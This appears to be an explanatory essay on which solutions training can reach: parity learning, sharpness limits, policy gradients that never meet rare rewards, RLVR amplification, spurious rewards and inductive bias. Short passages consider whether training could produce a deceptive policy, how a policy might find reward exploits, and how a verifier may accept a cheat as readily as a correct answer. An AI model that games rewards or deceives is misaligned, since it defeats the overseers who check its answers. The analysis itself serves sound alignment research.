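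Rules such as "respond if conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all present" form an evolvable class if each condition is present half the time, independently of the others. For this rule, a circuit that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. A mutation that makes it respond only when condition 1 is present reduces the error to 3/8, while one that uses the irrelevant condition 4 instead reduces it to 1/2. Adding a relevant condition therefore helps more than adding an irrelevant one, but both help, and a later mutation can replace the irrelevant condition.

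Parity functions are not evolvable under the same distribution of conditions, however the organism encodes its circuits. Evolving them would require either the population or the number of generations to grow exponentially with n. Valiant acknowledged that parity may seem biologically unnatural, but said his theory predicts this because evolution could not produce parity circuits. This is weak evidence for the theory, since organisms would also lack these circuits if they had no use for them.

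Valiant's definition is demanding and also excludes some simple rules. One example is the class of linear separators, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reports Vitaly Feldman's result that, if the conditions may occur with any frequencies, the process cannot guarantee performance even slightly better than chance on this class. Ordinary learning algorithms handle linear separators well. Valiant's definition requires success on every member of a class, so a lineage might still evolve a particular separator or parity function.

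### Small hidden subsets

A random subset of 30 positions usually contains about fifteen of them. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied much smaller subsets, which gradient descent did learn. They trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. For every combination of string length and number of hidden positions, every kind of network reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs at the best step size they tried. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also succeeded when each update used enough examples.

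The number of training steps rose steeply with the size of the subset. For k hidden positions among n, it grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the theoretical minimum for gradient descent with noisy gradients. On larger problems, the number of steps grew even faster.

We can tell from the gradient of a single neuron which inputs determine the parity, even though the neuron cannot compute the parity itself. If each bit is +1 or −1, the correct label is the product of the hidden bits. The neuron adds up five inputs with equal weights and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The loss falls as the output agrees better with the label. If the hidden bits are the first two inputs, the gradient step raises each of their weights in proportion to 3/16 and lowers each of the other three weights in proportion to 1/16.

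The difference shrinks quickly when the subset is larger. For a neuron with 31 inputs, the same calculation gives these figures, ignoring whether the weight rises or falls:

| Hidden inputs | Change to a hidden input's weight | Change to any other weight | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | 95 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | 81,000 |
| 6 | 0.00028 | 0.000055 | 6.5 million |
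| 8 | 0.000055 | 0.000017 | 160 million |

The last column gives the number of examples at which the sampling error is about as large as the change to a hidden input's weight. Barak and colleagues showed that for this kind of neuron the number of examples grows roughly as n^(k−1).

They also found that the loss is a poor guide to whether training is making progress. In most of their networks, the loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but the weights moved gradually towards the solution throughout the flat period. If SGD had been searching at random, some runs would have succeeded almost at once, and none of a million runs did. A flat loss curve therefore does not show that a solution is out of reach.

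### Making parity easier to learn

Extra feedback can make a solution reachable without changing the solution itself. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built each example from several small pictures of sloping lines, and the network had to determine whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. When networks received feedback only on this final answer, training slowed as the number of pictures grew, until the researchers saw no progress at all. Training was much faster when networks also received feedback on the slope in each picture. The researchers trained these networks for 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 for the networks that received feedback only on the final answer.

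The choice of training examples can have a similar effect. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) notes that neural networks can provably learn parity from certain imbalanced inputs. To see how an imbalance can help, suppose the subset contains two bits and each is 1 three-quarters of the time. The string is then odd a quarter of the time when the first bit is 1, and three-quarters of the time when it is 0. Each bit in the subset carries some information about the label by itself, and bits outside it carry none, so a network can improve by finding one bit in the subset.

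Transformers can also break the task into stages by writing out intermediate results. For eight bits, they can combine the bits in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two, so each stage only requires the parity of two values at a time. According to *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, no gradient method with finite precision can solve the general task directly in polynomial time when the inputs are uniformly random, but transformers can solve it in about log k such stages. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn functions of a few hidden bits, including parity, through either reinforcement learning or training on worked examples. But *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that training on worked examples followed by standard reinforcement learning failed on a chain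 of parity problems. Training succeeded when the researchers revealed part of the reasoning to the model and adjusted how much they revealed.

A transformer may also do worse when the data contain an easier rule that is only partly right. *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) compares transformers with simpler networks on noisy parity tasks. Its experiments suggest that a strong bias towards simple solutions helps transformers learn from noisy data. But when the data contain such a rule, the same bias often prevents them from minimising the loss on certain highly complex functions.

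These are all small artificial tasks, and none of the results identifies a behaviour relevant to AI alignment that gradient descent would fail to find. Parity is hard to learn because partial solutions do not reduce the loss. Someone who argues that training cannot produce a deceptive policy, for example, would need evidence that deception also brings no benefit until it is complete, and that the model has not already learned the necessary parts for some other reason.

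### Good solutions that training moves away from

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests another reason why parity is hard for transformers to learn. Researchers can construct transformers that compute parity, but the loss changes sharply around some of the key parameters. This strong curvature can make gradient descent move away from a solution even after coming very close to it.

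Take a single parameter x with the loss

L(x) = ½λx²

The minimum is at x = 0, where the loss is zero, and λ measures how strongly the loss curves there. The gradient is λx, so a step of size η gives

x(new) = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. If λ > 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started.

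Let η be 0.1, so that the limit is 20. With λ = 5 the factor is 0.5, and a parameter that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With λ = 30 the factor is −2, and from the same starting point the parameter moves to −2, 4 and −8. Both minima have a loss of zero, but gradient descent converges only to the one with λ = 5.

Suppose the loss at each point is the smaller of 2.5x² and 15(x − 3)². This gives a wide minimum at 0, where λ is 5, and a narrow one at 3, where λ is 30. If training starts at 3.01, where the loss is 0.0015, and η is 0.1, the parameter moves to 2.98, 3.04, 2.92, 3.16, 2.68, 3.64 and then 1.72. By then it has left the narrow valley, and further steps take it to 0.86, 0.43 and on towards 0. Gradient descent has moved away from a nearby zero-loss solution and towards a different one, much as a high mutation rate can drive a population off a steep fitness peak. If η were 0.05,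 the limit on λ would be 40 and the parameter would settle at 3.

Momentum, which many training programs use, also changes the limit. It adds a fraction β of the previous movement to each new step. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the limit for the standard form, Polyak momentum, as (2 + 2β)/η. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9 this is 38, so training would stay at the minimum with λ = 30. For Nesterov momentum, a variant, the limit with the same settings is about 13.6.

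### The edge of stability

The loss of a neural network curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness of neural networks while training them by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from all the training examples. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, and then stayed at or just above that value.

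The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods, whereas on a parabola training would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it in several kinds of image classifier and in a transformer trained on text.

The effect was large for VGG, a standard image network. When the researchers approximated training with infinitely small steps, the network's sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping 2/η above that peak would require a step size below 0.0009, and training to 99% accuracy would then take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which 2/η is 12.5, reaching the same accuracy took 329 steps.

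In a separate run on a smaller network, they reduced the step size partway through training, which raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped at the new limit. This is good evidence that the step size had been keeping the sharpness from rising further.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes Damian and colleagues' explanation of why training does not diverge. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the parameters bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction. Because the real loss is not a parabola, the bouncing also causes a slow drift towards regions of lower sharpness. The parabola example therefore exaggerates the danger of divergence. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the limit affected which regions training passed through but did not stop the networks from reaching a low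 loss.

The exact value of 2/η applies to full-batch gradient descent without momentum, which developers almost never use for neural networks. Under SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches of examples do lower it. *The Road Taken* (2026) measured sharpness under several other full-batch methods, including a version of the widely used training algorithm Adam. It found systematic departures from the predicted limits and proposed a corrected formula that removes most of the discrepancy. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (September 2026) also uses a correction that depends on the training algorithm.

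Even a precise limit on sharpness would be hard to turn into a prediction about behaviour. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether sharp solutions differ from flatter ones in any important way. Until someone connects sharpness to what a network does, developers cannot use the limit to tell whether training will discard an honest policy or a dishonest one.

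## Rewards that reinforcement learning never encounters

In the parity task, the developers supply the examples and all their labels, whereas a reinforcement learning system gets feedback only on the actions it takes. Even an enormous reward may therefore have no effect on training if the system never takes the actions that would earn it.

### The policy gradient

Suppose a system plays a game with no chance events. Let τ be one attempt at the game, meaning the whole sequence of actions. Let π(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces this attempt, and R(τ) the total reward it earns. The policy's expected reward is

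J = sum over all possible attempts of π(τ)R(τ)

Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J. There are usually far too many possible attempts to add up, but the slope of π(τ) equals π(τ) times the slope of its logarithm, which gives

∇J = average of R(τ)∇log π(τ)

The average is over the policy's own attempts, so the training program can estimate it from a sample. The program has the policy play a batch of games and records the reward from each. For each game, it then shifts the parameters in the direction that makes that attempt more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

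Take a system that presses one of two levers. Lever A pays 10 and lever B pays 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and presses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the logarithm is then 1 − p after pressing A and −p after pressing B, so the expected gradient is

10p(1 − p) − 1(1 − p)p = 9p(1 − p)

This is 2.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.009 when p is 0.001. In the second case, about 90% of batches of 100 attempts contain no press of A. Every attempt in such a batch receives a reward of 1, and each one makes the policy slightly more likely to choose B. Many algorithms subtract the average reward first, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than average. The update from these batches is then exactly zero. With or without this correction, lever A's reward has no effect until the system presses A, just as a variant's fitness has no effect in the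 selection formula while its share is zero.

### A million points for 300 exact actions

In the exchange about selection arguments, Turner imagined a glitch in StarCraft that would give AlphaStar, the system DeepMind trained to play the game, a reward of one million for performing a particular sequence of 300 actions. A policy that exploited the glitch would score far better than one that merely played well. Turner argued that training would not produce such a policy in any realistic amount of time, because SGD updates the policy on what happened in the games it played.

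Suppose the policy takes each correct action with probability 0.5. This is generous, since a StarCraft player has far more than two options at each moment. The probability of performing the whole sequence is 0.5³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Even with a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang, the chance of finding the glitch would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴.

If each action has its own parameter, as in the lever example, the glitch contributes about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to the expected gradient for each parameter. This figure averages a huge update that almost never happens with an update of zero the rest of the time. If the glitch paid 10⁹¹ instead of a million, its contribution to the expected gradient would be about 2.5, slightly more than the lever example gives at p = 0.5, but its contribution to the actual updates in any feasible run would still be zero.

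Small changes in how likely the policy is to get each action right make a very large difference:

| Probability of each correct action | Probability of all 300 | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 53 trillion |
| 0.95 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 million |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 20 |

A policy that already performs most of the sequence for some other reason may therefore find the glitch quickly. Partial rewards also help. Suppose the game gives a small reward after every ten correct actions. Even at a probability of 0.5 per action, the policy gets ten in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts. If it learned each group of ten from a single success, it would need about 31,000 attempts to learn all thirty groups. So the example does not suggest that training generally cannot find reward exploits, and it does find many that take fewer lucky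 steps.

### Early successes and exploration

A policy's chance of finding a reward can also fall during training, as the policy comes to favour actions that have already been rewarded. Turner suspected that AlphaStar might settle on ordinary strategies so quickly that it would never find the glitch, even in an endless run, though he said he hadn't checked the mathematics. This can happen if the chance falls fast enough. If the chance of finding a reward stays at one in 1,000 per attempt, the system will find it eventually. But if the chance starts at one in 1,000 and falls by 1% with every attempt, the expected number of finds over an infinite run is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the probability of ever finding the reward is below 10%.

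The usual example of a policy that settles early, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, mainly illustrates a badly chosen reward. OpenAI trained a system to play the game, which gave points for hitting targets but not for finishing the race. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing. This does not show that training missed a better-scoring policy.

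A small change turns the boat race into an example of a missed reward. Suppose circling earns 10 points and finishing the race earns 100. When the boat reaches the lagoon, it circles with probability 0.8 and sails on with probability 0.2. It still sails badly, so it finishes only one in fifty of the races in which it sails on. Sailing on therefore earns an average of 2 points, and the policy gradient makes circling more likely, which gives the boat less practice on the rest of the course. The boat would have to finish more than one in ten of those races for sailing on to earn more than circling. The policy that finishes every time scores ten times as much as the one that circles, but the policies in between score worse than both, like the designs in the valley of the three-bit example.

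Developers can counteract this by rewarding variety or novelty. One might also argue that training a very capable system would require encouraging inventive exploration, which would uncover more of the available rewards. This is plausible for the boat, which would reach new stretches of the course if it sailed on. Exploration would also help the system find the glitch if each correct action led to a visibly new situation. But if nothing unusual happens until the 300th action, rewarding novelty doesn't help the system choose among 2³⁰⁰ sequences.

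Earlier training can make some behaviour even rarer than it would be by chance. A system that plays chess well keeps its king behind its own pieces. If developers then reward it for moving the king out towards the enemy pawns, it may play a very large number of games without once earning the reward. Its existing habits are enough to cause this, even if it isn't protecting its goals.

### How often a base model finds the answer

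Language models are in a similar position to the chess system. Developers first train a base model to predict text, and may then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Without the base model, reinforcement learning would almost never find a response that earns a reward. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) could write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and almost all of them would be gibberish. The base model makes sensible responses likely enough that some earn rewards. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the base model also limits the search, because responses unlike those it already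 tends to write are rare and usually wrong.

To test this, they used pass@k, in which a model answers a problem k times and passes if at least one answer is right. If each answer is right with probability c, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − c)^k. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing with 256 attempts. When k is large, pass@k therefore measures how many problems a model can solve at all, rather than how reliably it solves them.

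Training can raise pass@k for small k and lower it for large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts. With 100 attempts, the base model averages about 93%, while the trained model cannot exceed 50%.

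Yue and colleagues found this crossover on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

In one experiment, they followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, as training went on. These are its scores on competition problems that it had not trained on:

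| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at 256 attempts were much smaller than the gains at one attempt, and not every algorithm produced them. One of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, Reinforce++, scored 69.7% at 256 attempts on the same problems, slightly above the base model. The evidence that these runs added little is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning must narrow what a model can do.

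A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) warns that biases in base models can produce correct answers by coincidence. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading responses to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model gave at least one response with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 they examined, so lucky guesses do not explain most of its success there.

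They also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

The amount of sampling during training helps explain this pattern. At each step of the 450-step run, the model was given 128 problems from a set of 2,000 and answered each one eight times. That works out to about 230 attempts per problem over the whole run. If the base model would have solved a problem once in 10,000 attempts, training probably never rewarded a correct answer to it, unless practice on other problems had made one more likely.

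Distillation avoids this limit because the distilled model learns from a stronger model's solutions. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Even among the solutions a model does find, training favours the common ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that the policy collapses onto the valid strategies most likely at the start, unless training includes a penalty for departing from the original model. In practice, this penalty may not preserve variety. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, the model did about as well as without it when given one attempt, but much worse when given 128.

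### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, then a reward that carries no information about correctness might sometimes do the same. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. They then trained copies of it with different rewards:

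| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

When the probability of a reward was zero, every gradient was zero, so the model did not change. But randomly rewarding just one answer in a thousand eventually produced large gains.

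Models from other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, mostly improved little or got worse with the same random or wrong rewards, so the effect of training depended on the starting model. Under a random reward, every answer has the same expected score, so the objective gives no reason to predict any particular change.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its responses although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to as much as 95.6%. They got much of the benefit without training by making the model begin with the words "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered a Llama model's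 score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The reason random rewards favour a common habit over a rare one is less obvious. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward for each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If the rewards are random, the resulting increases and decreases in an answer's probability cancel out on average. But GRPO also uses clipping, which blocks further changes to a token's probability once it has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, from its value when the model wrote the answer.

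*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping can favour tokens that are already likely. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, clipping blocks upward pushes above 0.6 and downward pushes below 0.4, and the two effects are about equal. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping then blocks only downward pushes, so the token tends to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain, and some runs improved while others got worse by chance.

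### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that the random rewards had instead brought out the Qwen model's memory of MATH-500 problems and their solutions from its original training data. To test this, they gave the model the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Neither model could complete any problem from a newer set, released after the Qwen model.

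They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in anyone's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its performance. Shao and colleagues had already seen a weaker effect on recent problems. On the 2025 AIME, written after their models' training data ended, the rewards other than the correct one changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

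This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 gains overstate how much random rewards can improve mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that memorised answers are the whole explanation, since long arithmetic expressions may also give the model less opportunity to use its other habits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes another study of random rewards, with training data that the researchers believe was free of this problem. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never used code.

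Researchers have not settled the matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, leaked test data and the general strength of the model as competing explanations, and notes that the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. Shao and colleagues themselves warn in their revised paper of February 2026 that Qwen models can show large gains without any real improvement in capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training a model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

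### Can longer training add abilities?

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues, finding that prolonged reinforcement learning could expand the range of problems a model can solve beyond that of its base model. If so, the crossover in shorter runs may occur partly because training stopped early.

Running the same procedure for longer does not always improve the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that one extended run suddenly got much worse at programming problems and that others stopped improving. The researchers restored progress by resetting the optimiser and replacing the reference model with the latest version of the policy. The penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model, so replacing that model lets the policy move further from the original.

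Later results support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model, giving its single most likely answer, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's response can make it perform nearly as well as its trained counterpart. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two scheduling and sequence problems and found that higher scores often came from superficial rules of thumb rather than new strategies.

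The best evidence on the other side comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which followed problems that a base model had not solved once in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some from a benchmark the model had not trained on. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of problems solved within 256 attempts can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones. When the researchers restricted updates to problems on which the model had failed all eight attempts, the total rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

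Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different features of different models.

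As of October 2026, the evidence favours amplification as the main effect of short training runs, but also suggests that training can sometimes make a model solve problems that were practically out of its reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how the first effect can lead to the second. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 44,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in five attempts. Each step uses an old skill, but training can now reward a complete solution that it would almost never have encountered before. The 300-action glitch was easy to find for the same reason, because the policy already got 99% of the actions right.

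Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows how much this depends on the rewards and the starting model. The answers were long decimals, so the model rarely earned a reward under the usual all-or-nothing rule, and training was unstable. They switched to giving partial credit for close answers. After this training, the Qwen model did better in a single attempt than its untrained version did in the best of 16, but a Llama model trained with the same rewards did not.

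## How training chooses among solutions with similar scores

Many policies may tie for the highest score in training but behave differently afterwards. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever a person approves of its answer. In the exchange about selection arguments, Chan expected that enough of this training would produce an agent that tries to maximise human approval. Turner proposed rival criteria, including human approval until next year combined with extreme approval in unfamiliar situations that involve cheese-making. This year's rewards fit that criterion as well as they fit plain approval.

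A training program uses only the rewards it receives. If two criteria would have produced the same rewards, then training from the same starting network with the same random choices produces the same final network, whichever criterion the developers had in mind. Similarly, if the training data fix a policy's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions but contain no information about 20 others, more than a million policies (2²⁰) tie for the top score.

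*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalises this argument for reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier, the program that marks answers right or wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, one correct and one a cheat. The training run would be identical if their roles were swapped, so no algorithm can identify the correct one using the training record alone, even if the record includes every response, probability and gradient. Developers need other evidence, such as checks by a person.

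Training may be more likely to produce one policy than another with the same score. Researchers call a process's tendency to end at some of the tied solutions rather than others its inductive bias, which is whatever makes P(s) differ between solutions with the same M(s). One objection to Turner's example is that a rule with a date and an exception is more complex than plain approval, so training is less likely to produce it. Turner thought this was reasonable, but noted that it concerns how training works and no longer relies on the score. Another participant pointed out that trained systems often carry on as intended in new situations. For example, image classifiers work on new photographs, and game-playing agents cope with new starting positions.

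### Networks can fit random labels

Fitting its training data does not explain why a network does well on new data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They labelled each of the 50,000 training images with a random category. Standard networks still learned to reproduce all the labels, which they could only have done by memorising them, since there was no pattern to learn. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, also fitted the training images but classified most new images correctly.

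A network that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels can also fit 25,000 correct labels and 25,000 wrong ones. Its score on the correctly labelled images alone would not distinguish it from a network that had learned to recognise cats and trucks. Bad solutions with perfect training scores therefore exist for ordinary tasks too, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

### How much room a solution takes up

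One explanation is that the good solutions take up more of the parameter space. Many parameter settings make a network behave the same way, and some behaviours correspond to far more settings than others, much as most RNA sequences fold into a small minority of shapes.

A neuron with two weights takes two input numbers, and each pair can be drawn as an arrow. The neuron outputs yes if the arrows point less than 90 degrees apart. Training requires a yes for one input at 0 degrees and another at 60 degrees. Any weights pointing between −30 and 90 degrees, a range of 120 degrees, meet this requirement. For a new input at 80 degrees, the neuron outputs yes if its weights point above −10 degrees, which covers 100 of those 120 degrees. If a developer picked directions at random and kept only the neurons that met the training requirement, five in six of those neurons would output yes for the new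 input.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) investigated whether real training behaves like such a random draw. The researchers compared two probabilities for a function f that fits a training set S:

- P_B(f|S), the probability of getting f by drawing a network's parameters at random and keeping only the networks that make no training errors. This is the Bayesian posterior of the title.
- P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD or one of its variants ends at f when it trains the network until it makes no training errors.

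The probability that SGD found a given function correlated closely with that function's probability in the random draw, across several standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of functions had most of the probability in the random draw, and SGD mostly found those same functions. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias in these networks. On this view, the architecture already makes simple functions that generalise well far more common than others, and SGD mostly finds these common functions.

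They also found smaller differences that depend on the optimiser, but they compared only networks that fit a fixed training set perfectly. This account is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the policy determines which examples it learns from, as in the case of the two levers.

### What the optimiser contributes

The optimiser can decide between exact ties. Consider a model with two parameters, a and b, and a single training example. The model's output on that example is a + 2b and the correct output is 5, so the loss is

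L = ½(a + 2b − 5)²

Every point on the line a + 2b = 5 has a loss of zero. The gradient is (a + 2b − 5) times (1, 2), so gradient descent always changes b twice as much as a. Another training program, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves every parameter by the same small amount. On a new example, the model's output is 2a + b.

| Method | Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Output on the new example |
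|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 7.6 |
| Sign of the gradient only | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. Their predictions for the new example differ because training started from different points or moved in different directions.

In this small case, gradient descent also agrees with the volume account. It takes each starting point to the nearest point on the line. If a and b start at independent values from a bell curve centred on zero, the solutions have exactly the same spread as many pairs drawn from that curve, keeping only those that fall on the line. Under the sign rule the solutions have a different average, so a random draw no longer predicts the outcome.

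For larger networks, the agreement between SGD and a random draw depends on stronger assumptions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would approximately sample from the Bayesian posterior if its gradient noise were constant and equally large in every direction. Real gradient noise is neither, and the experiments on sharpness suggest that a large step size also prevents SGD from settling in some minima. In 2017, Ashia Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem that gradient descent solves without error on new examples, while Adam and two similar methods get nearly half of them wrong after fitting the same training data. But they designed that problem to show a difference between the methods, whereas *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* measured standard networks. Volume is therefore a reasonable first guess at which solution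 training will find in such networks, though the choice of optimiser can change the result.

### When one solution is simpler and another more accurate

Exact ties are less common than near ties, in which one solution fits the data slightly better and another is simpler. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how Bayesian inference trades accuracy against simplicity. For the region of parameter space around a solution, it defines a quantity called the free energy, which after n training examples is approximately

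F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss per example, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity. The Bayesian posterior assigns more probability to the region with the lower free energy.

A solution has a low λ if many nearby parameter values give almost the same loss. Suppose the loss near one minimum is x². To keep the loss below 0.0001, x must stay within 0.01 of the minimum. If the loss is x⁴ instead, x can be up to 0.1 away. For a permitted loss of ε, the range of allowed x is proportional to ε^(1/2) in the first case and ε^(1/4) in the second, and these exponents are the values of λ.

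Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but a λ that is lower by 5. The difference in loss adds 0.01n to A's free energy, and the difference in λ adds 5 log n to B's.

| Training examples (n) | Penalty for the less accurate solution | Penalty for the more complex solution | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | The simpler one |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
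| 10,000 | 100 | 46 | The more accurate one |

The odds between the two regions are approximately e raised to the difference in free energy, so at 1,000 examples they favour the simpler solution by about 45 billion to one. If the losses were exactly equal, the odds would favour the simpler solution at every n, by about n⁵ to one, and more data of the same kind would strengthen that preference. This makes plain approval more likely relative to Turner's rival criterion if plain approval has the lower λ, but λ depends on the network, and a rule that is shorter in English need not have a lower λ.

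In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this trade-off to explain why transformers sometimes learn a solution and later lose it. They trained small transformers to predict the numerical output for an input, given up to 15 earlier inputs with their outputs. A hidden list of eight weights, called a task, determined each output from its input, apart from some noise.

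The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks and reused them throughout training. A transformer could memorise those tasks and work out which one was in use, or apply ridge regression, a method of estimating the weights that also works for new tasks. Memorising gives the lower expected loss for any finite M, but as M grows, this advantage shrinks and the transformer has more to memorise.

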